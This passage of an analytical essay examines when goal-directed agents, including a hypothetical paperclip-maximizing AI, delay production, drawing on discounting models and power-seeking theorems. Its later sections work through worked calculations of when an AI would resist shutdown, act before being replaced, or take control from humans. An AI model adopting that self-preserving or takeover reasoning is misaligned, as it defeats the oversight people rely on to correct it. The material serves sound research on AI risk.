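Each further step in Hutter's example adds less than the one before, so even slight discounting at a constant rate eventually outweighs the gain from waiting. At step k, an agent with discount factor γ should wait only if 1/k² is greater than 1 − γ. It therefore acts at step 5 if γ is 0.95, and at step 32 if γ is 0.999. If resources instead grow by a fixed percentage forever, a small amount of discounting never outweighs the gain.

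The limit may also apply to the value of each year's output. For a completely patient agent with logarithmic value and no deadline, the earlier formula gives a yearly output of zero, which is not a best plan either. Using 0.5% of the stock each year instead of 1% halves output at first but gives more from about year 140 onward. Each smaller fraction likewise gives less at first and more later, but at zero the agent produces nothing.

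If returns diminish faster than this, a best plan exists. With η = 2, the value of a year's output approaches a ceiling, and a completely patient agent whose resources grow at 10% should use 5% of its stock every year. More generally, if η is constant and the agent has no deadline, a best plan exists whenever

ρ > (1 − η)g.

With constant returns, η is zero and the agent has to discount faster than its resources grow. With η above 1, the right-hand side is negative, so the agent doesn't need to discount at all. So how quickly returns diminish can matter as much as the agent's patience.

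In Shiell's version of the splurge problem, limiting how well off each person can be does not remove the paradox, because the number of people is still unlimited.

Some philosophers would avoid such puzzles by requiring every rational agent to have a bounded goal. Arntzenius and colleagues regard this as a last resort. They imagine a man who would give up a guaranteed dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if the number of extra years was large enough. His preferences seem coherent, and an unbounded scale of value describes them naturally. A forecaster therefore has no grounds for assuming that an agent's goal is bounded just because the agent is rational.

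### Committing to a date

An agent that sees the problem might pick a date that is good enough, such as year 100, and commit to it. But for a goal without a ceiling, "good enough" has no natural meaning. With 10% growth and 5% time preference, any date the agent picks yields less than 1% of the value it would get by waiting another century. The threshold has to come from something other than the goal and the rates, so an observer who knows only those can't work out which date the agent will choose.

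The agent also has to keep its commitment to start producing in year 100. When that year arrives, it has the same reason to postpone production that it had the year before, and a plan it can revise will not prevent another delay. Its values have not changed, unlike those of a person who procrastinates because their preferences shift.

Arntzenius and colleagues examine this problem with a story in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Suppose she decides on one piece at a time and knows that no decision will influence later ones. Taking the next piece always gives her more apple and never makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number. They conclude that rationality requires her to take every piece, which gets her expelled. In their view, her reasoning is sound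 and she suffers because she cannot bind herself.

This conclusion is controversial, because many people would say that a policy with such a bad result can't be rational. Arntzenius and colleagues reply that agents face decisions one at a time, so a rule against only the whole series gives an agent no reason to change any one of them. Both sides can agree that it is valuable for an agent to bind itself in advance. A paperclip maximizer in this position would gain a great deal from machines that switch to making paperclips on a fixed date and that it cannot reset.

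### When growth runs into physical limits

The machines in the example can always find more metal, and Koopmans's model allows output to double whenever capital and labour double. A real agent eventually runs short of something. *Limited factors and why optimal growth has led to destruction* (2025) adds such a limit to a model of economic growth. In that model, extremely impatient agents never invest. Very patient agents invest until capital reaches its maximum, which takes a finite time, and then consume at a steady rate forever.

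The speed of light sets a limit that no agent can avoid. Suppose the agent sends out probes in every direction at a constant speed, through space in which matter is evenly spread. After t years it controls a sphere whose radius is proportional to t, so its resources are proportional to t³. They grow by an amount proportional to 3t² each year, and dividing the increase by the total gives a growth rate of

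g = 3/t.

Growth is 10% a year in year 30, 1% in year 300 and 0.1% in year 3,000. If the agent has to stop expanding in order to produce, it should switch when growth has fallen to its discount rate ρ, at t = 3/ρ. That is year 60 for an agent that discounts at 5% and year 3,000 for one that discounts at 0.1%. Even an agent that discounts at 0.001% would switch after 300,000 years, which is short compared with the age of a galaxy. In a flat region, such as the disc of our galaxy, resources would eventually grow with the square of time, and the agent would switch at t = 2/ρ.

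These are the latest dates that this kind of growth can justify. The frontier can't move faster than light however much matter the agent reserves, so most of the matter behind it does nothing to speed up expansion. The agent could turn that matter into paperclips from the beginning and keep only what its probes need, much like the agent in Bostrom's note that never stops launching probes. As with the logistic curve, the growth added by one more unit of reserves is the relevant figure, and here it may be close to zero long before 3/t falls to ρ.

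The calculation also assumes that the discount rate is constant. Hutter considers agents whose weight on a reward falls as 1/t², which makes them more farsighted as they age. Their discount rate is about 2/t, which is always below the cubic growth rate of 3/t. If such an agent had to choose between expanding and producing, it would keep expanding as long as cubic growth lasted, and so would an agent with no time preference. For both, the delay ends only when there is no more matter within reach, which will eventually happen because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away faster than any probe can follow.

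### Waiting for a colder universe

An agent that has finished expanding might still have reason to wait if its resources will be more productive later. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) suggests that this explains why we see no alien civilizations. Early civilizations might have spread out, secured enough raw material and then gone dormant until the universe is colder. The paper calls this aestivation, the word for an animal's sleep through a hot summer.

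Their argument rests on Landauer's limit. Erasing one bit of information requires at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat. A computer can avoid most erasures by running its operations reversibly, but it must still erase bits to correct errors and create blank memory. The coldest surroundings available over the long run are the cosmic background radiation, now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. This radiation cools as the universe expands, so the same amount of energy can erase more bits later. A civilization that waited until the temperature reached its minimum could perform about 10³⁰ times as many erasures.

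The delay ends because the universe's temperature has a minimum. If the universe cooled forever, a civilization would always do better to wait longer and could put off using its resources indefinitely, a possibility Sandberg and colleagues mention. Instead, the temperature levels off after about 1.4 trillion years, because the universe's accelerating expansion produces a faint radiation that never cools. They suggest that 270 billion years might be another sensible time to start, since errors would by then depend more on quantum effects than on heat.

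A 10³⁰-fold gain over 1.4 trillion years averages about five billionths of a percent a year, so a civilization that discounted at a millionth of a percent a year would not wait. Sandberg and colleagues expect advanced civilizations to be very patient, partly because they will have reduced the risks to their survival and partly because impatient ones would never undertake projects on this scale. They also suggest that a civilization could pause its own thinking so that the wait would seem instant. This helps only if the civilization discounts by experienced time rather than calendar time, and it would still be exposed to dangers that arose during the pause.

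Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the physical argument. Erasing a bit means moving its entropy, or disorder, somewhere else. Sandberg and colleagues implicitly assume that it has to go into the background radiation, but any system below its maximum entropy can also absorb it. For example, if a civilization has a hot body and a cold body, heat flowing between them can drive an engine that erases bits and moves their entropy into the colder body, until the two temperatures are equal. This does not depend on the temperature of the background radiation, so the civilization can erase the same number of bits today as in a trillion years.

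The present universe is full of such unevenness. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilization gains nothing by waiting until it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up all the unevenness within it. The same reasoning covers any activity that requires work, including arranging matter as desired, so it would apply to making paperclips. With nothing to gain from waiting for a colder universe, even a very slight time preference would favour starting at once.

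They concede that an incentive to wait appears after that point. The only temperature difference left is then between the exhausted matter and the cooling background, and a civilization that uses it too often wastes most of it. Their formula implies that, for matter starting at the background's temperature, waiting until the background is 100 times colder yields seven times as many erasures as using the difference after each tenfold drop. Using it continuously would yield almost nothing.

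Sandberg confirmed that Bennett and colleagues had summarized the original argument fairly, but the exchange doesn't settle what would happen in the distant future. Bennett and colleagues assume that the background radiation can absorb unlimited heat, and they ignore much of the effect of the universe's expansion on it. They acknowledge that a more realistic treatment might undermine both the original argument and their reply, and might also remove the late incentive to wait.

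## Judging choices that do not fit a growth curve

The calculations so far need a growth rate, but many choices don't have one because waiting gives the agent more options instead of more of one resource. For example, a graduate might be able to take the only job on offer, or spend a year at college and then choose among five other jobs. The graduate still has to decide whether the extra options are worth a year's delay.

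Researchers often model such choices as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in some state and chooses an action, and these alone determine the probability of each possible next state. Each state gives a reward, and the agent tries to maximize the total, discounted by the factor γ at each step. In this setting, power means access to many futures that could turn out to be valuable.

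### One job now or a choice of five later

Suppose each job lasts forever and gives a fixed reward every year, while college gives none. The graduate knows how rewarding each job would be for them, but an observer doesn't, and so treats each job's reward as a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

The job on offer is then worth 0.5 on average. The best of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1), so the best of the five later jobs averages 5/6. It starts a year later, which reduces its value to 5γ/6. College is therefore better on average when

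5γ/6 > 0.5, or γ > 0.6.

A γ of 0.6 a year corresponds to a pure time preference of 51%, so all but very impatient graduates would do better on average by waiting. The same expression, 5γ/6, happens to give the share of graduates who should choose college. That share is 75% when γ is 0.9 and 83% when graduates don't discount. The remaining 17% are just as patient, but the job they most want is already on offer.

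The result depends on college giving no reward. If college gave an average reward of 0.5, as the job on offer does, it would be the better choice on average for any γ above zero. Gaining options is a reason for delay only in that it can outweigh the output lost in the meantime.

A longer course requires more patience. If college takes n years, the graduate should go, on average, only if n is less than 0.51/ρ, which is about 10 years at 5% time preference and 51 years at 1%. Adding more jobs at the end extends this limit to at most 0.69/ρ, or 14 years at 5%, because even the best job can't be worth more than 1. An agent whose resources grow at 10% has no such limit, because its eventual output keeps rising.

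Collecting options one at a time raises the puzzle of endless delay again. If a graduate has one more job to choose from each year, the average value of the best one rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on, as in Hutter's example of the lazy immortal agent. A graduate who didn't discount would therefore never start work.

### What holds however impatient the agent is

The college example compares average values under one assumption about rewards. It illustrates why options matter but doesn't prove anything about goals in general. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved more general results. They define the power of a state s as

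POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the discounted total the agent gets by following the best plan from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E is an average over possible goals. The factor at the front converts the total to an amount per step. In the example, the job has a power of 1/2 and college has a power of 5/6 for every γ. A graduate with a γ of 0.5 should still usually take the job. The power values do not reflect this because the definition excludes the reward for the current state, so it does not count the year without pay.

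Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards and consider every way of rearranging it among the states. An action is favoured for "most" goals if at least as many arrangements favour it as favour the alternative. Counting this way lets them make claims about goals without assuming that rewards are evenly spread between 0 and 1 or specifying how likely each goal is.

The first result holds at every γ. Suppose one action leads to a set of possible futures, and another leads to a copy of that set, with different states in the same roles, and possibly to further futures as well. If the agent can't reach those states in any other way, the second action is best for most goals. The proof swaps the rewards of matching states. Whenever an arrangement of rewards makes the first action strictly better, the swap makes the second strictly better, so the first can't be strictly better in a majority of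 arrangements.

For example, if one college leads to two jobs after a year and another leads to five different jobs after a year, most goals favour the second college. The result does not apply to the choice between college and the job on offer, because the options must also match in timing, and exchanging the rewards of two jobs doesn't make the later one start sooner. This first result therefore helps an agent choose between options that take equally long, but not decide whether to wait. Turner and colleagues describe the symmetry it requires as hard to satisfy.

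### What needs an extremely patient agent

Their second group of results applies to many more environments but assumes that γ equals 1. The agent then maximizes its average reward per step over an endless future, so a temporary loss makes no difference. Turner and colleagues compare two sets of possible long-run outcomes that don't overlap with each other or with the remaining outcomes. They prove that if the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, the agent tends to end up in the larger set.

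College is now usually the better choice, because if the six jobs have different rewards, five-sixths of the arrangements put the best job beyond college. Being switched off is a single state that the agent can't leave, so avoiding it is also better under most goals when several other long-run outcomes are available. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthens this result from at least half of the arrangements to at least three-quarters in a small example with three other places to stay. The paper suggests that in the video game Pac-Man, which offers far more ways to stay alive, perhaps one reward function in a million would make it best to die at once.

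These results assume that delay does not reduce the value of a reward. An agent with γ equal to 1 would study for a million years to get a job that pays slightly more, so the results indicate which outcome it will pursue but not how long it should spend reaching it. The puzzle of endless delay also does not arise, because the results cover only processes with a finite number of states, and resources that multiplied forever would need infinitely many.

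Real agents may discount a little, so it matters how close γ must be to 1 for results at γ = 1 to hold. Turner and colleagues prove that if an action gains power at γ = 1, it still does so when γ is near enough to 1. They leave for later work whether the same is true of the share of goals that favour an action. For any one agent, how close γ must be depends on how much better the distant option is. If the best job after a one-year course is worth 0.80 and the job on offer is worth 0.79, the graduate should wait only if γ exceeds 0.9875.

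### When the more powerful option isn't the better one

Patience can also change which position is more powerful. Compare a one-year course that leads to two jobs with an unpaid two-year course that leads to five. At the start of the courses, the first has a power of 2/3 and the second 5γ/6, so the longer course gives more power only if γ is above 0.8. Turner and colleagues describe a case where a position loses power as the agent becomes more patient. The agent can move between two states but can stay in only one. If γ is near zero, only the next step matters, and having two states to choose from gives a power of 2/3. At γ = 1, the power falls to 7/12, because the agent can visit the other state at most every second step.

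The option with more power isn't always better for most goals, even when the agent is extremely patient. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which going north leads toward three possible long-run outcomes and going northeast leads to only two of them. With evenly spread rewards, north has a power of 3/4 and northeast 2/3. But northeast is better for two-thirds of goals, because going north first would only delay an agent that already knows it wants one of those two outcomes.

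The value of waiting also depends on how easily the agent is pleased. If all six jobs are worth between 0.9 and 1, the job on offer averages 0.95 and the best of the five later jobs averages 0.983. College is then better on average only if γ exceeds 0.966, which means a time preference below 3.4% a year. If instead each job has a 1% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worthless, the job on offer averages 0.01 and the best later job averages 0.049, so college is better on average for any γ above about 0.2.

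In this last case, at γ = 0.1, the job on offer has the higher average value, but more goals favour college (about 5%) than the job (1%), and the rest are indifferent. An observer should count goals to predict what a randomly chosen agent will do, and compare averages to find out what waiting is worth.

Tarsney proves that differences like these make it impossible to rank all options by power. He models choices as decision trees that branch until they reach a final outcome. He assumes only that the agent isn't indifferent to everything, that no pattern of values is ruled out, and that each pattern is as likely as its rearrangements. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely than not to choose it. If it extends the range of possible results in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would accept a small enough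 risk to get there. By the same reasoning, it would accept a short enough delay.

Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome's probability to 25%, leaving the rest at about 8% each. An agent that likes nine outcomes equally and hates the tenth has a 100% chance of getting an outcome it likes with the first option and a 92% chance with the second. An agent that wants only one outcome has an 11% chance of getting it with the first option and a 25% chance with the second. Which option gives the agent more power depends on its goal, so we can't predict which one it would wait for without knowing something about that goal.

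Tarsney makes an exception for an agent that could come close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better than that for any goal, so the ranking problem does not arise. Such an agent might accept a long delay if its present prospects were poor. But someone who expects a future AI to be one of many actors, none able to dominate, can infer much less from the value of power.

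### More plans, but more left to chance

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines what an agent would choose if its desires were random, and finds tendencies rather than guarantees. If the agent can commit to a complete plan, it is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. This is compatible with the claim that most goals favour gathering options first. A fully patient graduate has six plans, one for each job, and is equally likely to prefer either of any two. Five of the six begin with college, so the best plan usually does too.

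Gallow accepts that random desires favour acts that open up later choices, because those acts allow more plans. But he adds that these plans are less predictable, and that random desires also produce a bias against leaving things to chance. He doesn't know which bias would be stronger in a given case. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) briefly lists what Gallow found that agents with random desires would tend to do: keep their options open, keep their current goals, and leave less of the future to chance.

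Suppose the graduate in the college example gets the job they want only half the time, and otherwise gets one of the five at random. The average value of a place at college falls from 5/6 to 2/3, and waiting is worthwhile on average only if γ exceeds 0.75. If they always get a random job, college is never better on average, no matter how many jobs it leads to. Options justify delay only to the extent that the agent will be able to choose among them later, and this is often harder to foresee when the delay is long.

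### Taking resources the agent does not value

An agent may also wait to collect resources from places it doesn't care about. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, models the universe as a finite number of regions. As Thorstad explains it, the agent assigns a value to the state of each region and wants the largest total over a fixed number of steps. At each step it divides its resources among the regions, chooses what to do in each, and saves anything left over. Spending resources in a region can change its state and also bring in more for later steps.

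Suppose an agent makes paperclips in one region and is indifferent to a forest in another. Spending a tonne of steel on logging equipment brings in three tonnes at the next step, and each tonne makes a million paperclips. Without discounting, the agent should log the forest until the last step, when the new steel would arrive too late to use. With a discount factor of γ per step, logging is worthwhile only when 3γ is greater than 1.

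The agent might cut down the forest without disliking it or wanting the steel for its own sake. Even an agent that values the forest might cut it down if the gain were large enough. If it valued the standing forest as much as five million paperclips, it would refuse a net gain of two million paperclips but accept one of ten million.

An agent's values can therefore affect its growth rate as well as what it produces. In the earlier model with machines and no time preference, the final output phase lasts 1/g years. If an agent that strips every region grows at 10% a year, and one that spares the regions it values grows at 5%, the second should switch to producing output ten years earlier. An observer who saw the second agent stop expanding might think it was impatient, when it stopped early because sparing those regions slowed its growth.

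Thorstad objects that this model is about trade-offs between values, and so does little to establish that agents with many different goals would seize power. The result does depend on the agent caring too little about the regions it exploits. The model is still useful for predicting delay, because it identifies what an observer would need to find out: how much the agent gains from exploiting a region, whether it has time to use the gain, and how much it values the region as it is.

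### From keeping options open to taking control

Neither model shows that an agent would wait until it had disempowered humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. Their theorems assume that the agent follows the best possible plan and observes the full state of its environment. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the results to many decision procedures that aren't optimal. In it, he also predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. This prediction goes well beyond what the theorems establish.

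An agent can gain power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings, but who would each give way if another suggested something different. Each of them has absolute power over the order. He expects more conflict when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

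Thorstad's central objection is that arguments for catastrophe conflate claims of very different strength. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Likewise, an agent could want some power without wanting total and permanent control. An argument that AI agents would disempower humanity would have to show that they would seek that much power despite everything else they value.

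He also questions whether counting states is a good way to predict behavior. Suppose designers replace the single state of being switched off with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but which it can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favor entering it. Either designers can remove the danger by offering a Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent will see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, in which case counting states was never a good way to predict what the agent would do.

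The same problem affects the college example. If we describe the job on offer as ten jobs that differ only in the colour of the office door, and give each its own random reward, the best of them averages 10/11. The job on offer then beats college at every γ, although the graduate's situation has not changed. Extra options justify waiting only if they differ in ways that matter to the agent.

Thorstad argues that even a sound count shows only what would happen if the agent's values were rearranged. Suppose someone could help an old woman across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most rearrangements of an ordinary person's values would favour one of the crimes, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have turned out that way. Upbringing and moral learning make some values much more likely than others, and he expects the same of a capable AI trained in reasonably well-chosen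 environments.

Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney doesn't claim that AI systems will have random goals either, but notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be alarming. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how reliably training produces the intended goals, which none of these theorems cover.

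Predicting that an agent will delay production requires fewer assumptions than predicting that it will cause a catastrophe. An agent could spend ten years improving its options without seeking control over anyone, as the graduate does at college. But a short delay does not guarantee safety, since an impatient agent could do a great deal of damage by turning everything within reach into paperclips today, without first acquiring more power.

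## Adding the risk of being destroyed or replaced

Even a perfectly patient agent has a reason to start producing early if it might not survive until its switching date. Economists usually model this risk with the method Yaari (1965) used in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* for people who don't know how long they will live. *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models* (Bommier, 2007) explains that this method weights the value of consumption at each age by the probability of being alive then. If the hazard rate h is constant, we can therefore reuse the formula for the switching date, replacing ρ with the effective discount rate ρ + h.

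Suppose the agent whose machines can build more machines or make paperclips has 10% growth, a deadline of 100 years, no time preference and a 4% hazard rate. Destruction ends its work but leaves its finished paperclips intact. The agent should expand until year 87, then make paperclips for the remaining 13 years or so. Without the danger, it would expand until year 90. Under this plan, it has about a 97% chance of being destroyed before it makes any paperclips.

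The plan still gives the highest expected output. If the agent survives to year 87, it has about 6,100 machines and can expect to make about 61,000 units with them. It has a 3% chance of surviving that long, so its expected output is about 1,900 units, some 75 times the roughly 25 units expected from producing from the first day. While the agent expands, its stock grows by 10% a year and its chance of survival falls by 4% a year, so the expected number of machines grows by 6% a year. Starting production at once would be best only if the hazard rate were 10% or more.

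An agent may also be unsure how dangerous its situation is. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that a known, constant hazard leads to a constant discount rate, while uncertainty about the hazard can make the discount rate fall with longer delays. Suppose an agent thinks its annual hazard rate is equally likely to be 1% or 20%, an average of 10.5%. If it is still operating after 20 years, its hazard rate is probably the lower one, and the average falls to 1.4%. With 5% growth and a deadline of 100 years, an agent that knew its hazard rate was 10.5% should produce at once, but the uncertain agent should expand first, because most of its expected output comes from the case where the rate is 1%.

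### Why some agents would refuse the gamble

A 3% chance of a huge output appeals only to an agent that values output in proportion to its size. Consider an agent that wants exactly 20 units and has no use for fewer or more. Its best plan is to expand for seven years and then produce for ten, which gives it a 51% chance of finishing. Producing from the first day would take 20 years and have a 45% chance of success. Waiting until year 87 to produce would cut the chance to 3%, and the extra output would have no value to the agent.

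Less extreme goals fall in between. If an agent values the square root of its total output, 10% growth in its machines raises the value of its eventual output by 5% a year, just above the 4% hazard. If it has to choose a single date to switch to production, it should choose about year 75. If it values the cube root, the value grows by 3.3% a year, which is below the hazard, so it should start producing immediately. Diminishing returns to total output change the plan here because the agent may not reach its deadline. They made no difference earlier, when it was certain to reach it.

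Bommier objects that Yaari's approach leaves out this kind of caution, because it assumes preferences under which the danger of dying raises the discount rate by the same amount however much a person dislikes risk. Bommier instead proposes a model in which people have no time preference but dislike risk to the total value of their lives. They prefer to consume early, because someone who saves and then dies young has had a life that was both short and poor. Their discount rate is therefore higher than the hazard rate, and it rises with their aversion to risk.

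He proves that, as long as the pattern of mortality stays the same, his model can match the standard model's predictions almost exactly. So if an agent starts producing earlier than its hazard rate warrants, an observer can't tell whether it is impatient or cautious. The two explanations make different predictions if the danger changes. If its survival were certain, an impatient agent would still discount, but a cautious agent with no time preference would have no reason to.

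### Whose destruction matters

Which losses count as destruction depends on the agent's goal. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) distinguishes a person's own death from the extinction of humanity. A purely selfish person discounts for both risks, because either event would end their consumption. If births keep a family at a constant size, someone who cares about the whole family line discounts only for extinction, because each generation that dies has successors who can consume in its place.

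An AI that cares only about paperclips might be indifferent to losing one copy of itself if other copies keep pursuing the same goal. Suppose it starts with thousands of machines and loses 4% of them each year in separate accidents. The best switching date is still year 87 and the expected output per starting machine is still about 1,900 units, but the agent is now almost certain to get close to that amount. A wasp colony is in a similar position when its workers die one at a time. A risk-averse agent that would reject a plan with a 4% chance of total destruction each year could accept this steady loss. Anyone estimating h therefore needs to know which events would end all work toward the agent's goal, since a single order to shut down every copy could matter far more than frequent failures of individual copies.

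### When danger is a reason to acquire more

Hazard makes waiting less attractive only if waiting does nothing to reduce it. Suppose an agent's resources can't grow, and it faces a hazard rate of 12% a year for the next 100 years. If it produces one unit a year from the start, it can expect to produce about 8 units. If it spends the first five years making itself safe, it has a 55% chance of surviving them and can then produce for 95 years, so it can expect about 52 units. Unlike the agents without growth in the earlier examples, this one gains by delaying, because it uses the delay to remove the danger.

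The agent needs to be fairly patient, because it gives up output now for output spread over the rest of the century. With a time preference above about 7% a year, it should produce at once and accept the danger. The five years of investment must also cut the hazard rate from 12% to below about 6.6%, the break-even point. At 4%, the agent can expect 13 units, which is still more than the 8 it can expect from producing at once, but at 10% it can expect only 5.5.

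A risk that the agent can't remove also makes protection against other risks less valuable. Growiec and Prettner describe this as a paradox for humanity, since people who recognise a greater risk of extinction become more impatient and so have less reason to invest in preventing it. In the same example without growth, lowering the hazard rate from 2% to zero would raise expected output from 43 units to 100, while lowering it from 12% to 10% would raise expected output only from 8.3 units to 10.

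*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) applies similar reasoning to an AI that people might shut down. At each step, the AI earns a constant reward and faces a probability p of shutdown. It can keep cooperating or take a one-time penalty to end human control. If its discount factor is γ, cooperating means in effect discounting by γ(1 − p) per step, which is the step-by-step version of adding the hazard rate to pure time preference. With a γ of 0.99 and a p of 1%, cooperation is worth about 50 steps of reward, and freedom from shutdown is worth 99 before subtracting the penalty. The AI would therefore gain by ending human control if the penalty were less than about 49 steps of reward. With a γ of 0.9 and a p of 10%, that limit falls to 3.7 steps. An AI with a γ of 0.5 would refuse even with no penalty, because it would miss a step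 of reward while making the attempt.

Saklakov concludes that, without strong alignment or institutional safeguards, a capable and far-sighted AI would choose confrontation by default. This depends heavily on his assumption that an attempt always succeeds. If a failed attempt ends in shutdown, the AI with a γ of 0.99 needs a more than 51% chance of success, even when trying costs nothing. He also assumes that the AI has no objection to taking control beyond the practical cost, and models an aligned AI as one for which the cost is prohibitive.

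People can also lower an AI's hazard rate. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) considers lines of AI systems that face serious failures and depend on humans to restore them. If humans prefer to restore the aligned ones, being aligned protects an AI against those failures. Suppose the agent with the 12% hazard rate faces breakdowns, and humans repair nine in ten of them as long as it cooperates. Its effective hazard rate is then 1.2%, and it can expect about 58 units by producing at once. If humans would stop repairing it when it tried to become independent, it does better by cooperating than by spending five years on its own safety, which would give it 52 units. According to the paper, this protection weakens as AI systems become able to restore themselves, or so numerous that humans can't look after them all.

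### Acting before the opportunity disappears

An AI may expect its developers to retrain it or replace it with a newer system. If the new version would pursue different goals, replacement is about as bad for the old version's goals as destruction. But the old version might also expect to become more capable if it waits, so it has to compare the rate at which its capability would grow with the rate at which it risks being replaced.

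Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of succeeding at something it can attempt only once. In a year its chance would be 30%, but there is a 40% risk that its developers will have replaced it by then. Waiting would give it an 18% chance overall (60% of 30%), so it does better to act now. If the risk of replacement were 20%, waiting would give it a 24% chance and be the better choice. Waiting is better only if the chance of surviving until the later attempt, multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds, is greater than the chance of success now. In this example, waiting is better if the risk of replacement is below one in three.

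This kind of delay has to end, because a probability can't grow past 100%. Suppose the AI faces a 20% risk of replacement each year, and its chance of success would be 20% now, 30% after one year, 40% after two and 48% after three. To make up for the risk, each year of waiting has to raise that chance by at least a quarter of what it was the year before. It rises by a half in the first year, a third in the second and only a fifth in the third, so the AI should act after two years.

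Whether the AI expects its successor to share its goals also matters. In the first example, suppose that a replacement with the same goals would have the same 30% chance after a year. The AI should then wait if it thinks there is more than a one in six chance that its replacement will share its goals. Replacing an AI every few months therefore gives it little reason to hurry if each version inherits the goals of the last. If the goals change each time, frequent replacement makes a long wait unattractive, and the AI may either act early or give up on the attempt, depending on what it can get by cooperating.

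### Conflict compared with cooperation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the conditions under which an AI would seek power in ways its developers did not intend, which he calls going rogue. The AI must choose its actions by planning, carry out its plans, and consider plans that involve going rogue. It must also care about what happens in the world over a period long enough to gain power and use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might find extra computing power useful, but it may not have time to get any. An agent that needs three years to gain power and another two to benefit from it must look at least five years ahead and expect to keep its goals, and the opportunity to pursue them, for that long.

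Even an AI that meets these conditions has reason to go rogue only if it prefers doing so to its best alternative. Carlsmith asks how much the AI wants what it would gain, how much it objects to what it would have to do, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it would be if it didn't go rogue. He compares the AI to an employee who has a 50% chance of successfully stealing $10 million from her company. Her choice depends on whether she likes her job, minds lying and stealing, wants to spend the money as a fugitive, and fears getting caught.

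If S, F and N are the values the AI places on success, failure and not going rogue, and S already allows for anything it dislikes doing along the way, it should go rogue only if its chance of success is greater than

(N − F)/(S − F).

Say success is worth 100 and failure is worth nothing. If cooperation is worth 1, a 1% chance of success is enough, but if cooperation is worth 60, the AI needs a 60% chance. Making failure worse also raises the threshold. If cooperation is again worth 1 but failure is worth −50, the AI needs a 34% chance.

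*Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) had already focused on the comparison with cooperation. Shulman argued that Omohundro's drives are less threatening in an AI that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of success, because a lower chance of winning also weakens its motive for conflict. Developers who can't make an AI reliably safe might still reduce the danger by giving it wants that people could satisfy with few resources, and by credibly promising it a larger share of what it could gain through aggression.

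In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon illustrates the first of these ideas with an AI that wants copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If a trillionth of the universe is enough to make them all, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10% chance of everything, but if it would need the whole universe, it prefers the gamble. In *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, Shulman argues that aversion to risking resources is common to many different goals, with only a narrow class of exceptions. A paperclip maximizer with no limit on how many paperclips it wants looks like an exception, since twice the matter makes twice the paperclips.

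Salamon suggests that even very large goals might make an AI cautious. If the AI gave a small probability to strange physics that would allow vastly more resources than the known universe contains, it might care mostly about running experiments to test that possibility. A small, secure share of the universe could then be nearly as useful to it as the whole. This argument is speculative, and it fails if the experiments require most of the available matter.

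An offer of cooperation also has to be credible, which is harder when the reward comes late, because people might break the promise or lose the power to keep it. If the promise has a 4% chance of failing each year, a reward due in ten years has only about a two-thirds chance of arriving. Salamon notes that it is easier to trust people with small promises that they can keep quickly. She adds that a powerful enough AI would be more likely to win a conflict than to receive its reward, so no bargain would hold. The risk of replacement can also make cooperation less attractive, unless people promise to deliver the reward even after they retire the AI. For an AI that only wants paperclips to be made, no matter who makes them, such a promise could be as good as a reward delivered in its lifetime.

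Carlsmith thinks it is unclear whether a superintelligent AI would usually have enough reason to go rogue. In much of the classic literature, the AI can take over easily and in many different ways. The risk of failure then hardly matters, and the AI can probably find a way of doing so that it doesn't object to, so even a slight preference for control could be enough to motivate a takeover. An AI with a moderate chance of success has more to consider, including whether that chance would be better next year.

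### When expansion creates the danger

Expansion can put an agent's resources at risk, for example when the agent has to rely on others to gather them. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) models this with an economy in which the strong can take everything from the weak. A paperclip-making AI begins with no power but can spend resources to gain some. If each increase in power brings in more resources than it uses, the AI keeps gaining power until it can take everything that humans own.

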